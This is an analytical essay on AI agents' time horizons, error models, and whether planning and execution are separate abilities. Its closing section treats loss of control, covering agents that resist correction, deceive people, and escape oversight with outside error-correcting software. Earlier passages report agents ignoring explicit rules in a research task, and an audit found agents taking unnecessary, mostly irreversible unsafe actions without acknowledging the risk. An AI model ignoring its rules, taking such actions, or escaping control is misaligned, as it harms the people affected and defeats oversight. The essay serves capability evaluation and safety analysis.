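METR's researchers also emphasise reliability. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that announced the measure, they write that agents seem to be held back more by difficulty stringing actions together than by a lack of skills for single steps. According to the later version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, horizons have grown mainly because agents have become more reliable, adapt better when they make a mistake, reason more logically and use tools more skilfully.

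Greater reliability on single steps is an improvement in execution. The other items on METR's list are harder to classify. An agent that adapts to a mistake may repeat a step more carefully or change its plan, and better reasoning helps with both. Execution therefore has a large role in METR's account, but METR does not quantify it.

The formulas don't distinguish execution errors from planning errors either. Sinha and colleagues say their calculation applies to any long task. If an agent chose the wrong next step 1% of the time but carried out every step perfectly, its success rate would fall with task length exactly as it would if the agent always chose the right step but made an execution error 1% of the time.

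Success rates can fall exponentially with task length even if an agent's errors are not random. Suppose an agent can never do one subtask in 100 and always succeeds at the others. It will complete about half of all tasks with 69 subtasks, because about half contain only subtasks it can do. Repeating the same task would always give the same result, but the average success rate over many tasks would still fall with length as Ord's model predicts.

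### The 80% horizon as a test

A constant failure rate also predicts the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon. Setting 0.5^(t/h) equal to 0.8 gives t/h = ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), so the 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The table compares this prediction with METR's results for three models on its original set of tasks. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, collects METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5.

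| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Reported 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |

The reported 80% horizons are all shorter than they would be under a constant failure rate, and the gap is very large for Claude Opus 4.5. Kwa and colleagues had already found that 50% horizons were typically about five times as long as 80% horizons, whereas a constant failure rate would make them 3.1 times as long.

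Between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled but the 80% horizon grew by only about a third. The newer model seems to have improved much more on long tasks than on short ones. If it had simply made fewer errors on every step, both horizons would have grown by the same factor.

That pattern may not have lasted. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview on METR's chart at 4 hours. Its 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, so a constant failure rate would predict an 80% horizon of at least 5.2 hours. Mythos also falls short, but if its true 50% horizon is close to 16 hours, the gap is much smaller than for Claude Opus 4.5. Some of the gap for Opus 4.5 may have been noise in that model's estimates.

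### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

METR's own results contradict the constant-rate prediction's assumption that tasks that take people the same time are equally hard for an agent. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If GPT-5 made errors at random and at a constant rate, with a half-life of 2 hours and 17 minutes, it would have between a 40% and a 63% chance of completing each of these tasks. In six attempts at each task, it would get the same result every time on at most 7% of them, but it did so on two-thirds.

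A mix of easy and hard tasks also shortens the 80% horizon. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its 50% horizon over all tasks is about 3 hours, so the constant-rate formula predicts an 80% horizon of 58 minutes. The actual 80% horizon is 40 minutes, because the agent fails many of the hard tasks even when they are short, while the easy tasks keep its average success rate up at long lengths.

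Task difficulty rises unevenly with the time a human needs. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

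This is hard to reconcile with a constant failure rate per human minute. An agent with a half-life of 30 minutes should complete 95% of 2-minute tasks and 50% of 30-minute tasks, but Fithian's curve implies similar success rates on both. All three reported 80% horizons in the table fall in this flat range, where a small change in an agent's success rate could move its horizon by many minutes.

Execution errors can recur consistently, so a model that fails certain tasks in all six attempts does not necessarily lack knowledge or have a bad plan, even though random slips would not recur every time. When Pushkin and Abbé gave o4-mini a complete strategy for Checker Jumping, it still got some moves wrong more than half the time.

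### Failure rates that fall during a task

Another possibility is that agents fail more often early in a task than later. An agent that misunderstands its instructions may fail almost at once, while one that has set up its tools and understood the code may have passed the part where failure is most likely.

Hamilton (2026) tested this with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long people live or machines last. It adds one number, k, to Ord's formula. The chance of completing a task of length t becomes

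0.5^((t/h)^k).

The failure rate stays constant during a task if k = 1, rises if k is above 1, and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model he tested, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. For people attempting the same tasks, k was about 0.37.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord accepts the result and gives up his earlier hypothesis. He was persuaded because every model's k was significantly below 1. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since a more flexible curve always fits at least as well. He puts the typical value for AI agents at about 0.6. The table shows what different values of k would mean for a model with the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5.

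| Value of k | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Chance of completing a 24-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant failure rate) | 93 min | 4 min | 3% |
| 0.6 (typical AI agent) | 44 min | 15 seconds | 16% |
| 0.37 (people) | 14 min | 0.2 seconds | 28% |

A lower k makes a model less reliable on short tasks but more likely to complete very long ones. The 99% column includes a time of a fifth of a second, but no task in METR's set is that short, so the curve deserves little trust that far from the data.

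A falling failure rate explains only part of the gap for Claude Opus 4.5. A drop from 4 hours and 49 minutes to 27 minutes would require a k of about 0.48, closer to the human value. Ord had expected Hamilton to find such a value once METR released the data for this model. Hamilton instead found a k similar to that of other AI models, and Ord says he is "pretty puzzled". Hamilton used data that METR released around the beginning of February 2026, while the 27-minute figure comes from the original set of tasks, so the two results may be based on different tasks.

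Hamilton's data don't establish his conclusion that models get better as a task goes on. He used the time each task takes a human and whether the agent completed it, not when the agent went wrong. A mix of easy and hard tasks would produce a k below 1 even if the failure rate were constant within every task, because the long tasks that agents complete would mostly be the easy ones. Hamilton says that length and difficulty are nearly impossible to tell apart in METR's data.

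For the same reason, his result doesn't rule out self-conditioning. If an agent's early mistakes caused later ones, its failure rate would rise during a task and k would tend to be above 1, but differences between tasks could hide that rise. Agents that can test and repair their code also have a protection that was missing from the running-sum experiment.

The comparison with people also calls for caution. METR defines the length of most tasks by how long successful people took, so Hamilton measured human performance on a scale partly based on human performance.

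### The shape of METR's curve

METR estimates the 50% and 80% horizons from a fitted logistic curve, in which the natural logarithm of the odds of success falls by a fixed amount each time the human time for a task doubles. In work covered by METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), that amount averages about 0.6. The logarithm is 0 at a 50% chance of success and 1.39 at 80%, where the odds are 4 to 1. The task length must therefore halve 1.39/0.6, or about 2.3, times, which makes the 80% horizon about five times shorter than the 50% horizon.

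METR fits this slope separately for each model. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 correspond to a slope of about 0.4, so its success rate appears to fall more gradually with task length than usual. A few unexpected failures on short tasks, or successes on very long ones, would flatten the curve.

The logistic curve and Hamilton's Weibull curve describe the existing data almost equally well. Each fitted better for seven of the language models, and an analysis of all the models together slightly favoured the logistic curve. The two curves agree closely between success rates of 20% and 80%, but according to Ord, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

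OpenAI's internal figures provide a test that doesn't depend on METR's curve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. At a constant failure rate, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so the second figure should have been about 21%. In March the two rates were 23% and 13%, while a constant failure rate would have made the second about 5%.

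Here too, success falls more slowly with length than it would at a constant failure rate, possibly because the tasks differ. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that required writing code for the systems that run its models. If more of the longer tasks involved monitoring, agents would succeed at them more often than their length alone would suggest.

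The horizon also seems to vary greatly with the kind of work. Naam estimates 80% horizons of about 9 minutes for research work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, compared with hours on METR's tasks. The comparison is inexact because he adjusted OpenAI's figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and because an expert in a field may need only a tenth of the time METR's professionals take. But differences this large make it unlikely that each model has a single error rate per human minute for all its work.

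### Why these data can't separate planning from execution

None of these results shows whether agents fail because they choose the wrong steps or because they carry out the right ones badly. METR's agents receive instructions and a goal, but they make their own plans. METR records the same failure whether an agent repairing a program looked in the wrong file or found the fault and mistyped the correction.

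Longer tasks are also harder to plan. A 10-hour task usually has more steps than a 1-hour task, so there are more chances for execution errors. It may also involve more decisions that depend on each other, and a mistake in an early decision may not show until hours later. Either the extra steps or the harder planning could explain a fall in success as tasks get longer.

METR's choice of tasks strengthens this link. METR leaves out work that people could easily divide into independent parts, and would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that rule, a running sum of several thousand numbers would not count as a long task, because different people could add up different parts of the list. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals new problems. The tasks that best isolate execution are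 therefore largely absent from METR's measure, and those that remain require planning throughout.

The open-ended tasks in the November update suggest that something other than execution limits agents on some kinds of work. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks depend on judgment, so neither result looks like a failure to carry out a known procedure. A model could follow every step of a sensible method and still design an evaluation that isn't useful.

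### The missing experiment

To find out how much of the time horizon depends on execution, researchers would have to test the same agents on the same tasks with and without an expert's plan. Aghzal and colleagues did this for web tasks whose plans had about three sub-goals. Nobody appears to have done it for tasks that range from a few minutes to many hours, where the effect of length would show.

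An expert who had completed each task would write down its steps in order. The agent would then attempt the task without a plan, with a plan it had written itself, and with the expert's plan, using the same tools and token limits each time. The agent's own plan is a necessary control because having any list of steps in the context might help. If execution sets the horizon, the expert's plan should hardly lengthen it. If planning does, the expert's plan should make the horizon much longer and help most on the longest tasks.

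Researchers would need to control the plan's level of detail carefully. In debugging, the instruction "correct the date conversion in the payment module" already locates the fault, which is most of the task, while "find the fault and repair it" only restates the task. They could test several levels, from a list of sub-goals to exact instructions, and see at which level the agent begins to succeed.

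A plan would also save people time. If an expert needed four hours to find and fix a fault but a colleague with the plan needed only 20 minutes, an agent that succeeded with the plan would have done 20 minutes' worth of execution. Researchers should therefore also time people who have the plan. Otherwise they might conclude that the agent's horizon had grown when the plan had only made the task shorter.

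Some plans would have to change along the way, because a repair can reveal a problem the expert did not encounter. The researchers could let an expert revise the plan whenever the agent reported something unexpected, but they would have to make sure the expert did not also correct the agent's execution errors.

Testing an agent on the same tasks with and without a plan could give a more precise result than the time horizons do. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because its result depends heavily on which few long tasks METR included. Using the same tasks in both conditions would remove much of that uncertainty, since an unusually hard task would lower the agent's results both with and without the plan.

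## Whether execution is an ability separate from planning

A researcher can easily separate planning from execution in an experiment by writing the plan and leaving only the execution to the model, but it is harder to tell whether the two are separate abilities of the model. The table compares eight experiments that supplied a plan in some form.

| Experiment | What the model received | Who kept the state | Earlier answers visible | Length | Result |
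|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues, Tower of Hanoi | A recursive algorithm | The model | Yes, within one long answer | 127 moves with 7 disks, 255 with 8 | Models began to fail at about the same size as without the algorithm |
| Sinha and colleagues, running sum over many turns | Each step | The model | Yes | 15 turns | The best model made an error in more than half of its runs |
| Sinha and colleagues, sum in one answer | Every step at once | The model | No earlier answers | 2,176 keys | GPT-5 was right at least 80% of the time |
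| Panda and colleagues, arithmetic | A written procedure | The model | No earlier answers | 5 to 95 steps | Average accuracy fell from 63% to 20% |
| Pai and Xian, MD5 | A fixed order of tool calls | The model, while tools did the arithmetic | Yes | 196 calls | 21 of 34 finished digests were correct |
| Meyerson and colleagues, Tower of Hanoi | A rule for choosing each move | A program | Only the last move | 1,048,575 moves | No errors after voting, in a single run |
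| Pushkin and Abbé, Checker Jumping | A strategy without dead ends | A program | No | 143 to 195 moves | Success with voting fell from 76% to 0% |
| Aghzal and colleagues, web tasks | About three sub-goals | The website and the model | Not varied | About 7 actions | gpt-5-nano completed 36.4% of tasks |

In every case people had settled the method, at least in outline, before the model began. The experiments differ most in whether the model or a program tracked the state. A program tracked it in both the million-move run and Checker Jumping, but o4-mini still failed within 200 moves of Checker Jumping, even with voting. GPT-5 kept its own total over more than 2,000 keys. Tracking the state outside the model is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a long run. The models and tasks also differ, so the table can't show how much each condition contributed.

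### Two tests for separate abilities

Two abilities are separate if each can fail while the other stays intact, and if some changes improve one but not the other. Neuropsychologists apply the first test to patients with brain damage and call a positive result a double dissociation. The test requires failures in both directions because, if models failed only at execution, the execution tasks might just have been harder. For example, adding 2,000 numbers without an error may require more of the same general ability than planning a short visit to a website.

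Most of the experiments in the table can't meet this test by themselves, because they supply the plan and so don't show that the model could have made one. Meeting it requires the same model to produce a good plan and then fail to carry it out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes close, since it could write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks but could not list the moves for 10. It may have recalled the program from its training data, but the program would still count as a plan.

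### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The psychologist James Reason drew a similar distinction for people in his book *Human Error* (1990). A slip is an action that departs from what the person intended, as when a cook reaches for the sugar and picks up the salt. A lapse is a failure of memory, as when the cook forgets whether the yeast has gone in. A mistake is a fault in the plan itself, as when the cook adds the intended amount of salt but wrongly believes that salt makes dough rise.

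A wrong total in the running sum is a slip in this sense, because the model has nothing to decide once it has the next key. Another slip occurred when o4-mini left out a checker while copying a long row. When gpt-oss-120b skipped eight rounds of MD5, the error looked more like a lapse.

James Reason's categories depend on what the person intended, and nobody can observe a model's intention directly. In these experiments, the supplied plan serves as a proxy for that intention. This is reasonable for the running sum but less so for a large Tower of Hanoi, where the model may have abandoned the supplied rule and tried something else.

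Open-ended work makes the classification even harder. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes agents that had to produce research papers under explicit rules. They acknowledged the rules on exploration time early in the run but later ignored them. Both final papers exceeded their length limits, and in one of the two final runs the agent never used its credit for a paid review tool. The paper attributes these failures to poor management of the context window, which would make them lapses. But an agent that deliberately broke a rule because it judged its other work more important would leave much the same record.

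*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* measures how often agents depart from their own plans. It tested three open-weight models from 2026 on web, programming and household tasks. Each agent wrote a plan, kept it in its context, and acted one step at a time. A program checked whether the agent carried out the declared steps in order, with other actions allowed in between. On three of the four benchmarks, agents carried out the steps in order in 12% to 45% of runs.

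Results were worse for longer plans. The table shows the results for Qwen3.6-35B on Mind2Web, a set of web tasks. The last column assumes a constant 77% chance of keeping to each step and uses the midpoint of each range.

| Steps in the declared plan | Runs that kept to the plan | Constant 77% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 31.5% | 31% |
| 6–7 | 17.9% | 18% |
| 8–10 | 8.6% | 10% |

The match suggests that departures accumulate much as errors do in the running sum, though three averages could fit other curves too. It doesn't show that the departures were slips, since an agent that meets an unexpected page may be right to abandon its plan. The program's verdicts are also uncertain. On 100 household runs, its agreement with two human judges was 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges agreed with each other at only 0.35, so even people found it hard to say whether an agent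 had followed its plan.

### Sound execution of bad plans

In the clearest examples of the reverse case, such as Kimi-K2.5's faulty route across the grid, a program executes the plan. These examples show that the plan was bad, but not how well the model executes.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always completed the 31 moves of a 5-disk Tower of Hanoi but failed a River Crossing puzzle with an 11-move solution. It can probably recall the rule for Tower of Hanoi, while River Crossing requires it to find a safe order of crossings. Shojaee and colleagues note that this River Crossing puzzle has a vastly smaller search space than the 8-disk Tower of Hanoi, where the models began to fail, so the amount of search alone can't explain the result. The cause is still uncertain because Claude usually failed by making a forbidden crossing, which could result from bad planning or from losing track of who was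 on which bank.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* gives a further example, from household tasks. In one arrangement, the agent worked through its plan step by step and revised the remaining steps when necessary. The plans averaged about four steps, and the agents completed every step in every run, but they succeeded at only 55% to 66% of the tasks, depending on the model. In another arrangement, which split the task into a hierarchy of sub-goals, agents finished the whole plan in only 30% to 41% of runs but succeeded at 60% to 84% of tasks. Completing a plan is evidently different from reaching the goal. However, the first result is strong evidence of bad plans only if a step counted as completed when it had its intended effect, rather than when the agent moved on.

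*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) compares plans written by language models with plans found by a search program. After one attempt at repair, 23% of planning turns with gpt-oss-20b ended in an invalid plan, compared with 19% for Qwen3-32B and 4% for GPT-5 mini. Some valid plans had unnecessary steps or steps in the wrong order. On tasks where the models never produced an invalid plan, the search program still did 9.8 percentage points better, with a 95% interval from 5.1 to 14.4. Invalid plans can't account for that gap, although those tasks were not a random sample.

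Models can therefore make mistakes as well as slips, even on short problems. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* found that models usually missed the goal, that performance depended mainly on the underlying model, and that no prompting strategy solved the problem. No single study has yet measured both kinds of error in the same models on tasks of matched difficulty.

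### Changes that affect only one of them

The second test gives clearer results, at least for execution. Three changes reduced errors without altering the plan. A shorter history helped Gemma3-12B with the running sum, a numbered list of actions prevented most of gpt-5-nano's invalid actions, and voting removed the errors from the million-move run.

Changing how a model plans should likewise help only where planning is the obstacle. Adding the algorithm to the prompt made no visible difference on the Tower of Hanoi, probably because the models already knew it, but replacing a model's plans with ones from a search program did help with tool use.

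Comparisons between models also suggest that execution is separate from planning. Aghzal and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote much more compact plans than the other two models but was the worst at carrying out plans. About 41% of its actions left the page unchanged, compared with 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5. They recommend that developers treat planning and execution as separate skills. However, compactness is only one part of a plan's quality, and three models are too few to establish that the two skills vary independently.

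Forcing an agent to keep to its plan is another change aimed at execution. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* reports that on household tasks, a program that enforced the plan's structure raised DeepSeek-V4's success from 48% to 92%. This figure overstates the benefit of faithful execution, because the setup that reached 92% carried out several candidate plans and kept the best result. A fairer test is the setup that followed one fixed plan without revising it. It beat agents that merely had a plan in their context, but by margins that varied widely between models: 8 points for DeepSeek-V4, 1 point for Qwen3.6-35B and 36 points for Gemma-4-26B.

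### The case against separating them

"Execution" may only be a label for state tracking, retrieval and attention, all of which planning needs too. When the running-sum task was split into lookup, addition and carrying a total, the models failed only when they had to carry the total, which supports this view. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, reports similar failures in agents, which could click, type and write code but lost instructions about file formats, overlooked information that appeared along the way, and acted on screens that had since changed. Planning requires similar work. To choose the fifth crossing of the river, a planner must know who would be on each bank after the fourth.

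However, two abilities can share parts without being identical. Planning also requires choosing between possible courses of action, while computing a running sum does not. The objection would be much stronger if state tracking explained most planning and execution failures. In that case, a model's accuracy on tasks like the running sum would predict how well it plans, even among models of similar size and training. Researchers could check this with existing tests.

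A second difficulty in separating execution from planning is that thinking seems to improve both. It let models do much longer sums in one answer, and Shojaee and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which o1 did much better than older models on puzzles and decision-making. But thinking gives a model more computation and a place to write things down, which would help whether execution and planning are one ability or two. Its effects also vary. When agents had to choose which of four kinds of plan suited a household task, thinking lowered DeepSeek-V4's eventual success from 72% to 66%, left Qwen3.6-35B's at 67%, and raised Gemma-4-26B's from 56% to 60%. Choosing among four options is a narrow form of planning, so this is only a hint that thinking helps execution more reliably.

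Another objection is that it is unclear where a plan ends, because a step in a plan can itself be a goal that needs its own plan, as when a model unrolls an algorithm or turns a web sub-goal into clicks. When gpt-5-nano divided human sub-goals into smaller ones, 68% to 73% of those divisions allowed it to achieve a sub-goal that it could not achieve before.

The best way to separate execution from planning is to keep dividing the task until no choice remains. The running sum task does this, and the models still fail. The distinction is clear at that level but becomes less useful as the supplied steps get larger, so anyone who claims that agents fail at "execution" needs to specify how detailed their plan was.

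Finally, real work rarely has a planning phase followed by an execution phase. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, finds that they fail easily when turning reasoning into action, and that competence at sub-tasks doesn't reliably lead to success on the whole task. Much of the difficulty is in noticing errors and responding to them. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), agents that operate a computer usually notice their mistakes but solve the problem only 19% of the time, because the environment gives them too little feedback to confirm that a fix worked.

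This is a good reason to add replanning as a third category, as Aghzal and colleagues do by measuring it separately from planning and execution. It is a weaker reason to stop distinguishing planning from execution, because an experimenter can hold the plan fixed even if a working agent would not. On present evidence, planning and execution are best understood as overlapping abilities that can fail separately. There is much stronger evidence that execution can fail under a good plan than that a model can execute well and plan badly.

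### What this means for arguments about loss of control

Loss of control is a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. People who discuss it often treat long-term planning as the critical ability, since a system that resisted correction would have to pursue a goal over many steps while people tried to stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by independent experts, lists executing long-term plans among the abilities such a system would need.

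Its account of present limits combines several kinds of failure. Under a heading about long-term planning and unexpected obstacles, it states that on longer tasks agents "often lose track of their progress" and can't reliably handle unexpected inputs. Even a pop-up advertisement can derail them. Elsewhere it says simple errors can derail multi-step projects, and it lists multi-day projects among the things AI systems can't do independently. Losing track of progress is a failure of execution, and a pop-up calls for a change of plan. Neither shows that the original plan was bad. The review's figures of about two hours for a 50% success rate and 25 minutes for 80% are also out of date, since agents passed both within months.

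The difference matters because an agent that executes unreliably can fail even with a perfect plan. Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps, an agent does each one correctly 99.9% of the time, and any error is fatal. If the plan has a 50% chance of being sound, the agent succeeds about 18% of the time. Perfect planning would raise this only to about 37%. A better planner might find a shorter route or build in ways to recover from errors, but success would still depend on carrying out the remaining steps.

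Outside error correction can lift the same limit without changing the planning. If a program took a vote on each step and required a lead of three, execution would almost never fail and the agent would succeed about 50% of the time, even though the model itself would be no better at planning or execution. It would therefore be unwise to treat a model as safe because it loses its place after a few dozen steps when it works alone. Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to build programs that keep track of the state, restart the model and compare its answers, and models can write such programs themselves.

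That help is limited when steps are hard to check, as many would be for an agent trying to deceive people, because it could not test whether a lie had worked without risking discovery. Voting would also only ensure that the agent carried out its plan faithfully, so it can't fix a bad plan.

Poor execution does not by itself make an agent safe, either. A safety audit of the agent runs examined in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and the agents acknowledged no risk in 97% of them. An agent can do lasting damage with one wrong step in a harmless plan. Tests of whether a system could escape control therefore need to measure both its planning and its execution. They need to measure execution with and without the best outside help available, because a limit that appears only when the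 model works alone may disappear once someone connects it to other software.
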